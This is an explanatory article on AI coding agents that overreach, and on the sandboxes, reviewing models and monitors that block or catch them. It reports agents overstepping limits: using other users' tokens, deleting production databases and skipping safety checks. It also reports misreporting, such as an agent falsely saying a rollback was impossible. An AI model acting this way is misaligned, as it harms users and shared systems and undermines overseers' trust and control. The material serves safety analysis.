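# How unsafe and overreaching actions by AI agents are blocked, detected and corrected

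## What is an overreaching action, and where can it be stopped?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking actions through tools to complete a task, with little or no human input between steps. The tools let it run commands, edit and delete files, send requests to web services and change the settings of cloud infrastructure, the rented servers and storage where many companies run their software. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of about a million sampled actions.

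An agent overreaches when it takes an action its user did not authorise. It might delete files nobody asked it to delete, or log in with a password it found while looking for something else. Often it also finishes its assigned task, so a user who checks only the result may notice nothing wrong.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. A program sends the user's instruction to the model, together with a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is one concrete action it proposes, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The program executes the call, appends the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.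 A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls. The whole sequence of actions and results is called the trajectory.

The model only produces text. A tool call in that text cannot change a file until the surrounding program executes it, and before then other software or a person can block the call.

Every tool call runs under some account, usually the user's own. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, attributes this to speed and convenience. An agent that uses its user's account can start at once because nobody has to set up a separate identity. But it can also reach everything the user can, and other systems have trouble telling its actions from the user's. Security engineers have long recommended least privilege instead, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs.

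When an agent uses someone else's access, it is easy to confuse what it can do with what it is allowed to do. In this reference, authorisation means what the user or organisation has actually permitted. An agent is not authorised to take an action just because it has a working password or because the action would help reach the user's goal.

### Why nobody reads every step

Most agent work is still brief. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. But Anthropic found that turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and systems of several agents were already running for hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the self-driving company Nuro was leaving research agents to work overnight. Ten agents that each propose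 an action every twenty seconds would propose 14,400 actions in an eight-hour night.

The traditional safeguard, a prompt that asks the user to approve each action, works poorly at this scale. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. People are also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

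The stakes have risen because organisations are increasingly building agents into mission-critical systems, a trend that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, noted when it introduced joint guidance from six national agencies.

### What counts as overreach

An AI agent overreaches when the user's request is permissible but the agent's action falls outside it. People also use "unsafe AI" for at least two other situations, which call for different remedies. In one, a user asks for something harmful, such as software for stealing passwords, and the model should refuse. The fault lies in the request, and this reference leaves that case aside. In another, the user asks for something permissible and the agent does it badly, for example by writing code that doesn't run.

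*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent produced faulty code in 17.82% of these episodes and overreached on its own initiative in 10.20%. In another 38.33% it broke an explicit constraint, but only some of these violations are overreach in the sense used here, because they range from ignoring preferences about working style to running unauthorised destructive commands. The counts omit failures that developers missed or silently repaired.

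*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines overreach more strictly. An action counts as overreach if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a file of access keys. Considering such an action without taking it does not count.

It is hard to say what a user has implicitly authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard with conservative rules, which treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead judge actions by what a reasonable user would expect. Even a written rubric is hard to apply consistently. When they checked an automated judge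 of whether agents had treated questions as instructions, a human annotator agreed with it in only seven of ten cases. All three disagreements were over edits to comments or documentation, which the human had not thought worth counting.

None of these definitions depends on the agent's motive. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and help in a way the user would not approve. It may misjudge the blast radius (everything an action could damage if it goes wrong), for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. It may have a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it wrote the list. Or it may fall victim to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output to redirect the agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the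 same hidden text that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run unauthorised code or send data away.

### One deletion, five chances to stop or mend it

In a hypothetical case, a user whose disk is nearly full tells an agent to "clean up old files" in a project folder. The agent finds 4,000 files there that nobody has changed for a year and proposes one shell command that would delete them all. Most are leftovers from old versions of the software, but 200 are scanned invoices on a shared drive that appears inside the folder, and no other copy exists. Deleting them would affect every colleague who relies on that drive.

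**The model's own restraint.** The agent could delete the obvious leftovers and ask about the rest. It is well placed to do this because its input includes the whole conversation and every file it has opened. However, it has no information beyond that text, such as whether a backup of the invoices exists.

Experiments suggest that agents sometimes hold back from overreaching, but not consistently. Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents a similar request to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted that file. Stating the permitted scope in the request helps. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9% of runs when the request stated the scope and in 15.8% when it did not. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on the scenarios. With another model, GLM-4.6, the gap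 was 17.1 percentage points in the hand-picked set and only 2.6 in a larger, randomised one. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, recorded overreach in about one in five harmless tasks, but its scenarios are designed to provoke overreach, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday rates.

A flat prohibition works better than a hint, but it doesn't always stop the agent. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions and simulated continuations in which the agent needed to change a write-protected file. With no written rule about such files, each of the three models they tested got past the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. After the researchers added a project rule against it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

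**Fixed limits** are rules that the computer enforces whatever the model proposes. The most common is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. If the sandbox lets the agent read the shared drive but not write to it, the agent can't delete the invoices, even if the model classifies them as junk.

The rule works because it depends on a path, an account or a type of command, not on intentions. For the same reason, it can't stop a harmful action that falls within what it permits. If the invoices had been in the ordinary project folder, where the agent needs to write, the sandbox would have allowed the deletion. A sandbox also may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, while tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

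**Review before execution.** A person or a separate reviewing model approves or blocks the proposed call before it runs. Unlike a sandbox, a reviewer can compare the command with the request. Anthropic describes a case similar to the invented one, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase) and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic's reviewing model is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

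What a reviewer misses depends on the information it receives. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of earlier calls so that neither persuasive reasoning nor injected text can sway the reviewer. In the invoice example, the reviewer would see the request to "clean up old files" and a command that deletes 4,000 files, but not the folder listing that shows invoices among them. It would have to block the command based on the mismatch between a vague request and a sweeping deletion.

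Many actions never reach a reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model examined the other 720 and denied seven.

**Monitoring during or after the run.** A monitor can look at the whole trajectory. Suppose the agent deletes the files in forty small, unremarkable batches. A reviewer that judges one call at a time might approve every batch, but a monitor that keeps a running total could stop the agent at the tenth. Monitoring after the run can't prevent the deletions, but it may raise the alarm while the files can still be restored from the shared drive's recycle bin.

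Any monitor depends on its records, which can be incomplete. Qu and colleagues found that a log of shell commands systematically misses the use of coding agents' built-in reading and editing tools, so they added a second log from each agent's own event stream. Trębacz and colleagues want monitoring alongside their reviewer because a model that was hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

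**Recovery.** Once the command has run, someone can find out exactly what it deleted, but they can recover the files only from copies made beforehand. Rollback means returning a system to its state before an action, and coding agents offer a version of it. A Claude Code user can rewind to an earlier checkpoint, but according to Anthropic's documentation this undoes only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. It does not restore files that a shell command altered or deleted. The deletion in the invented example was a shell command, so rewinding would restore nothing, and the user would need a backup of the shared drive.

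Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions in its sample and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage to a system in only 11 of the episodes they collected. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, and five reached systems outside the project. The count is low partly because developers were watching and objected in time. Tang and colleagues doubt that such continuous review will scale as agents take on longer work.

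### Two ways for a safeguard to be wrong

A safeguard that decides whether to block an action has two error rates. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it stops.

Imagine a reviewing model that gives each proposed action a danger score from 0 to 10 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Over a week it scores 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous and 9,950 harmless.

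| Threshold | Dangerous actions blocked | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 of 50 | 20% | 100 of 9,950 | 1% |
| 4 | 47 of 50 | 6% | 800 of 9,950 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold catches seven more dangerous actions and stops 700 more harmless ones. This tradeoff exists because some harmless and dangerous actions look alike to the reviewer. A command that deletes 4,000 worthless files may be identical, character for character, to one that deletes 3,800 worthless files and 200 invoices, so no threshold can separate them. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better information or a better reviewer can reduce both. Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocked actions are harmless even at the laxer setting (100 out of 140).

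Anthropic's published figures show the same trade-off in a working system. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, had a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-block rate of 8.5%. Adding a slower second stage to recheck whatever the first flagged cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The false-block rates come from 10,000 real tool calls, but the miss rates come from only 52 real overreaching actions, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

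Setting the threshold as strictly as possible can make an agent less safe, even if a missed deletion is worse than a needless interruption. Trębacz and colleagues observed that users frustrated by interruptions switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write blanket exceptions. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

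## What kinds of overreach occur, and which have safeguards stopped?

Published lists of unsafe agent actions overlap a good deal but classify the actions differently. Some sort them by why the agent acted, others by what the action would do or how bad the result would be. The same blocked command can therefore count as a small misunderstanding on one list and a serious security failure on another.

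### Cause, effect and severity

Anthropic's four causes (overeagerness, a misjudged blast radius, prompt injection and a goal of the agent's own) are most useful after an incident, for deciding what to fix. If an agent mistook a shared database for a test copy, engineers might give it a separate account. If it obeyed text hidden in a web page, they should look at how they screen its inputs. Before an action runs, Anthropic wants its reviewing model to block it if it is dangerous, whatever the cause. The company did tune the reviewer to overeagerness and honest mistakes, because internal testing had found real examples of both. Overeagerness is hard to catch because there is no hostile plan to discover, and the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving carried past what the user authorised.

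A reviewer has to recognise an action's effects. Anthropic's default settings contain more than twenty block rules in four groups. Trębacz and colleagues set out OpenAI's shorter list for Auto-review, the reviewing model in Codex. Both lists use the term "exfiltrate", which means to send data somewhere its owner would not want it to go.

| Anthropic's group | Examples of what the rules block | Nearest items on OpenAI's list |
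|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting shared code history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Deleting data, exfiltrating data |
| Degrade security | Switching off logging, changing the agent's own permissions | Weakening security settings |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside sources, searching password stores for working keys, sending data to a service the user never named | Running untrusted code, exposing secrets |
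| Bypass review or affect others | Releasing software to customers, changing jobs the agent did not create | No direct equivalent |

OpenAI's list also includes following instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. That is a cause of overreach, so an agent that leaked a password because of a hidden instruction would match two items on the list. The list has no category for skipping a colleague's review or cancelling a colleague's job, though auto-review might still block either one under its general standard of serious or hard-to-reverse harm.

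Both companies consider the user's wishes as well as an action's effect. Auto-review approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. Anthropic's reviewer has exceptions. In August 2026 Anthropic described "hard denies", categories of action that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to run the command by hand or leave auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which the reviewing model replaces permission prompts.

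Severity is a separate question again. To study sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade actions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measures harm:

- 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

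The second scale records how explicitly the user asked for the action. Both scores are needed to identify serious overreach. An agent that deletes a production table on a user's orders gets a high harm score but has not overreached. Overwriting a scratch file that nobody mentioned is overreach, but it does little harm.

Anthropic applied the scales to sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

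Anthropic published no comparison between the model's grades and human ones. Qu and colleagues made such a comparison for their own benchmark by re-annotating 50 runs. On whether the agent had overreached, a yes-or-no judgment, agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Graders using an eleven-point scale would probably disagree more.

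The benchmark *SNARE* divides permission more finely. Its scenarios either allow or forbid an action, explicitly or by implication, or leave it unmentioned. They cover 24 types of overreach. Six are common in incident reports and similar sources, eight are less common and ten are rare. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to move an old database to a new layout and says nothing about passwords. All four agents tested opened a settings file in the same folder and copied live production credentials into files or logs that they left behind.

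That scenario shows a weakness in any harm scale. Copying a password into a local file does no immediate damage, and someone can delete the file. But if a colleague later shares the file, the copy could lead to harm near the top of the scale. A grader has to decide whether to score what the action did or what it made possible.

### Lists written with attackers in mind

Two widely used security lists cover much more than overreach. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its rankings of software security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. The ten entries, as Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present them, are:

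1. goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of human trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Most of the risks on OWASP's list for AI agents are weak points that an attacker could use, but at least two also cover agents that overreach with no attacker present. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse includes cases caused by ambiguous prompts or excessive access, and privilege abuse includes agents that unintentionally reuse inherited credentials.

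The last entry, rogue agents, is harder to apply because it depends on what kind of agent caused the damage, which is much harder to establish than the damage itself. OWASP describes rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and its example is an incident at the software company Replit. But Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 as a case of overeagerness on a harmless task.

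Microsoft's taxonomy classifies agent failures by whether they threaten security or safety and whether they are novel. A security failure compromises a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure harms users or society. Either can be novel, meaning unique to agents, or an existing problem of AI systems that agents make worse. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that Microsoft started from its own red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and then consulted internal teams and outside developers.

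This grid scatters overreach. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, give three hypothetical cases that a user would probably regard as the same problem:

- A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee through the personnel system. The taxonomy calls this excessive agency, an existing security failure.
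- A user discussing one record in a database says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. This is misinterpretation of instructions, an existing safety failure.
- An agent whose job is to add entries to a database finds the disk nearly full and deletes all the old entries to make room. This counts as a novel safety failure, in which the agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems.

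In each case the request was permissible, but the agent did something drastic that nobody had authorised. The categories may help a large company decide which team should handle a problem, but they are less useful for counting how often agents exceed their authority.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of further red teaming, and nearly all of them describe something an attacker does to an agent. Because red teamers act as attackers, they mostly find attacks, so the additions are little evidence of whether unprovoked overreach has become more or less common. Microsoft also makes a recommendation that applies to unprovoked overreach, which is to make approval requirements stricter the harder an action is to reverse and the more it could affect. This would mean using a severity scale before an action instead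 of afterwards.

### Three actions that auto mode blocked at Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default. In August 2026 the company reported three actions that the reviewer had blocked in their work.

In the first case, an agent tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive. It tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next.

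Permission to share a document inside a company doesn't include permission to publish it, though the agent's fallback made some sense because a public page would also have made the report available. The problem was detectable from the destination but not from the type of command, since agents upload files all the time. Anthropic has since described a rule that makes the reviewer check whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted location, but it doesn't say whether that rule was in place when this happened. Public uploads are also difficult to undo, because the user can delete the page but not the copies other people have made.

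In the second, much larger case, an agent in a long session tried to mass-kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, small packages of software that a cluster of machines starts and stops as units. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for. The agent may have used far too broad a command to clean up its own work, or it may have misunderstood whose jobs these were. The potential loss is also uncertain. Engineers usually save the progress of training jobs at intervals, so a killed job can often resume from its last saved state. The loss would have been much greater if the queued deletions had also removed the saved states.

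In the third case, a user asked for read-only billing access, enough to see what a cloud account was spending. The agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

The person would have seen the bills, and the task would have looked complete. But anyone who held that role or stole its credentials could have copied or deleted nearly everything in the account. The agent was about to give someone else too much access, whereas most discussions of least privilege concern the agent's own access.

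Anthropic reports the three cases together, saying that in each the agent either found a safer path or checked with the user before going on. In the case of the report, the user decided. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two happened with the pods or the billing role.

### Five examples from an incident log

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, and it adapted five entries to illustrate what auto mode should block. These are weaker evidence than the three cases above, because Anthropic writes that the reviewer would block such actions, not that it did. At least one of the actions seems to have been carried out, since the company lists the deletion of remote branches among its past incidents.

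Two of the five began with an instruction that did not specify exactly what to act on. One is the request to "clean up old branches" from the previous section, where the agent chose which remote branches to delete by matching their names against a pattern. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but not of that job, which might have belonged to someone else.

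Two more cases began when something failed. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for access, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens, which work like passwords between programs. Anthropic would block the search because those tokens might have been issued for a different task. In the other, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic would block the second attempt because the deployment could affect infrastructure that other people share.

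The fifth agent prepared a command to post a script as a GitHub Gist, a text snippet on a code-hosting site, so that someone could help debug it. Anthropic treats this as exfiltration because the user might consider the script confidential.

All five reasons are possibilities. For example, the branches may have mattered, the job could have been a colleague's, and the script may have been confidential. In each example the user's permission was in doubt, and Anthropic designed the reviewer to block in such cases without first establishing that harm would follow. This is a reasonable policy for a safeguard that often can't check the facts, but it means that a block doesn't show the action would have caused harm.

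### The same behaviour where nothing blocked it

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's early 2026 safety report on the model, provides evidence that such actions happen in practice. Before release, Anthropic staff used test versions of the model in their daily work and reported anything that surprised them. Several of their reports closely resemble the blocked cases.

A user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as another user's, and used it. Another time, it needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace messaging service, on the machine it was running on, and used it to post a question in a public channel from its user's account. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions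 on that machine, but had not told it to post messages in someone's name.

The model also behaved destructively. When it thought a process it had started was broken, it shut down every process belonging to the current user on that system. In a code repository, it wiped out changes the user had already made. In another task, it relied on an unsupported feature of an internal tool, even though the name of the setting it had to switch on included a warning against doing so.

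Most of these reports start with an obstacle, such as a missing login or a process that seemed broken. The failed upload, the authentication error and the failed deployment check fit the same pattern. When an agent can't reach its goal in the normal way, it will often look for another, which may involve using something it has no permission to use.

Anthropic also looked for incidents that staff had not noticed by running a monitor, another Claude model, over about 10% of the test versions' actions in Claude Code. The monitor found occasional further cases of the same kind, including the use of overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. The billing case may have started that way, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The system card gives no count of these incidents.

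The results were worse when the model operated a computer by clicking and typing in its graphical interface. Anthropic set up tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and watched for unapproved workarounds. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote the email from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. It also frequently got around interfaces that Anthropic had deliberately broken.

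Opus 4.6 kept overreaching in graphical tasks even when its instructions discouraged this, although earlier models had responded to such instructions. In coding tasks, better prompting fixed some of the problem, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly. The model seems to have become more willing to work around obstacles, but it was more cautious than its predecessor about destructive actions, such as overwriting a teammate's work, in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios.

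### Where the cases fall

The next table sorts the three blocked actions and the five log examples by Anthropic's classifications. Most of the placements are inferences because the company gave only short descriptions. The harm column uses Anthropic's 0–10 scale where the description has enough detail.

| Action | Cause | Effect | Harm if it had run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report on a public site | Overeager | Exfiltrate *and* cross trust boundaries | Depends on the contents |
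| Killing processes on 2,000 pods | Overeager *or* honest mistake | Destroy *and* affect others | Probably 7 or more |
| Granting an administrator role for billing | Overeager *or* honest mistake | Degrade security | Little at first, possibly up to 10 later |
| Deleting remote branches | Overeager *or* honest mistake | Destroy *and* affect others | Depends on whether copies exist |
| Deleting a job chosen by guesswork | Overeager *or* honest mistake | Destroy *and* affect others | Depends on whose job it was |
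| Searching for other credentials | Overeager | Cross trust boundaries | None until the agent uses one |
| Posting a script as a public gist | Overeager | Exfiltrate *and* cross trust boundaries | Depends on the contents |
| Skipping a deployment check | Overeager | Bypass review | Depends on why the check failed |

Half the cases could have come from either a misinterpreted instruction or overeagerness. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to both. The agent made an honest mistake if it believed the user wanted the remote branches gone, but it was overeager if it saw that the request was unclear and deleted them anyway to finish the task. An observer who sees only the command can't tell which happened, and the agent's own explanation may be unreliable.

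The effects overlap for the simpler reason that the groups describe different aspects of an action. Posting the report would have sent internal data outside the company and used a service that the user had never named. Either rule would be enough to block it, so the overlap does no harm in practice. But if a company published its denials by rule group, readers would need to know whether it had counted such an action once or twice.

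The table includes no cases of prompt injection or a misaligned model. Anthropic chose the log examples from cases of overeagerness and honest error, so the absence of the other two causes does not indicate how common they are.

### How much the blocked actions prove

The three blocked cases show that a reviewing model has stopped drastic unauthorised commands in real work, but not how often this happens. Anthropic picked them for an article announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it had an obvious interest in choosing memorable ones. It published no transcripts and didn't say how many actions the reviewer had examined at the company or how many others the reviewer had denied.

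The set of 52 real overreaching actions that Anthropic used to measure its miss rate doesn't fill the gap. Each action came from a session in which an employee refused permission or someone later flagged the action. Anthropic says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record and label it. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it took to find the 52.

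OpenAI's figures have a clearer denominator. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review denied seven. After four of those denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. This is evidence that blocking an action need not end the task, but the snapshot doesn't show what the seven actions were or whether any would have caused damage. Trębacz and colleagues add that the ratios depend on the work and on how strict the sandbox is.

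*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's own website, includes a figure that sounds much larger, from Gusto, which makes software for small businesses. One of Gusto's engineering teams found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026.

The Gusto and OpenAI figures differ less than they appear to, because Gusto's counts sessions and OpenAI's counts actions. If a reviewer denied 7 in every 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and the denials fell at random, a session of 150 actions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one denial. Gusto's agents might be denied more often per action than OpenAI's, or they might just have long sessions.

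The share of Gusto's sessions with denials, 10%, can't show that the reviewer is "doing real work" or that it stays out of the way of legitimate tasks, though Anthropic and Vorwerck both take it as evidence of both. At Anthropic's measured false-block rate of 0.4%, a session that sends the reviewer 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto could therefore have seen denials in a tenth of its sessions without any dangerous actions. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the figure alone doesn't rule it out.

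Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who says the agent had been drifting from his original request, and that the block made sense and came with an explanation. A user's confirmation of overreach is better evidence than a count of denials. But Kunsman is one satisfied customer quoted in a vendor's publication, and an agent can drift from a request without being about to cause harm.

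Kunsman also turns off auto mode for his most sensitive work, such as changes to production infrastructure, and checks each tool call by hand. If his colleagues do the same, Gusto's denials come mainly from its less dangerous sessions. If those denials were few or looked harmless, that would then reflect where people use the reviewer as much as how agents behave.

Even when an agent has overreached, a denial doesn't prove that it prevented harm, because another safeguard might have stopped the same action. For example, the agent that tried to grant an administrator role may not have had permission to do so. Gusto also routes many of its agents' requests through a separate layer that inspects them and restricts which tools they can use. Some actions would have been harmless anyway. If the report in the first case contained nothing sensitive, publishing it without authorisation would have caused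 only mild embarrassment.

The same doubt applies to actions that a reviewer lets through, because some apparent misses are disagreements about severity. In OpenAI's tests with synthetic prompt injections, Auto-review blocked 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They report that the reviewer allowed the additional actions mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

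Independent benchmarks can't supply the missing base rate either. Qu and colleagues and *SNARE* both find that the software around the model strongly affects how often agents overreach. In *SNARE* it accounts for 56% of the variation between combinations of software and model, against 21% for the model alone. But the two benchmarks differ on which software is safest. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had the lowest rates in Qu and colleagues' tests, between 0.2% and 4.5% depending on the model, while one OpenHands combination had the highest rate in *SNARE*, 57.2%. The scenarios and some of the models were different. Because the results depend so much on the test, nobody can multiply a benchmark rate by the number of sessions at Anthropic or Gusto to work out how many dangerous actions a reviewer should have encountered.

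To estimate how much harm its reviewer prevents, a company could take a random sample of denied actions and ask the users whether they would have allowed each one. Engineers could then work out what each action would have done, including whether another safeguard would have caught it, and score the severity of the result. None of the published figures comes from such a sample.

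## What happened when nothing stopped the action?

People can only estimate the harm a blocked action would have caused. In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, no safeguard stopped the AI agent. Three companies lost their production databases, which held the live data their customers relied on, and an Amazon service went down for a reported 13 hours.

These cases can't show how often such incidents happen. Three became well known because the owner of the data wrote about the loss, and the fourth because people familiar with it talked to a newspaper.

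### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in plain language and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for the business software industry, spent more than 100 hours building an app this way. He began posting about it on 13 July, his fourth day, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

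The agent had direct access to the app's live database. By SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had assumed the preview version of the app had a separate database, but it shared the live one. He had also declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. After nine days of work, some of its database queries came back empty, and it ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

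The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce it, so it worked only if the model followed it. Lim and Neo found that written rules don't always stop an agent, and Lemkin's failed even though he used capital letters.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had destroyed every version of the database. A more trusting user might have given up on the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Replit documentation that says a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have produced a plausible answer about a system it had no information on.

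Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post quoted by NDTV. He called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. He also promised a refund and a post-mortem. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the resulting feature, which gives developers a separate database for testing by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without the agent making any.

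SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze. Separating the databases matters more, because the agent could then have ignored all eleven warnings and destroyed only test data.

### Kiro, December 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a service called Cost Explorer that customers use to track their spending. In mid-December 2025, it stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026 and linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the cause.

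The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, which led to a 13-hour outage. A senior employee told the newspaper of two AI-related outages within a few months. One of the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that called the interruption brief and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before every action. Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that its computing,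 storage and database services had kept running.

Much of this is compatible with the newspaper's version, since an engineer could have held an overly broad role and also let the agent work unsupervised. The two sides disagree more directly about the second outage. Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. But The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal incident.

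Because AWS kept its report private, outsiders can't check what the engineer asked for, which command Kiro ran or how the team restored the service. The company did announce mandatory peer review for production access, but The Stack noted that Amazon had not explained who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A colleague who only approves an agent's access would not see what the agent then does with it.

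### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

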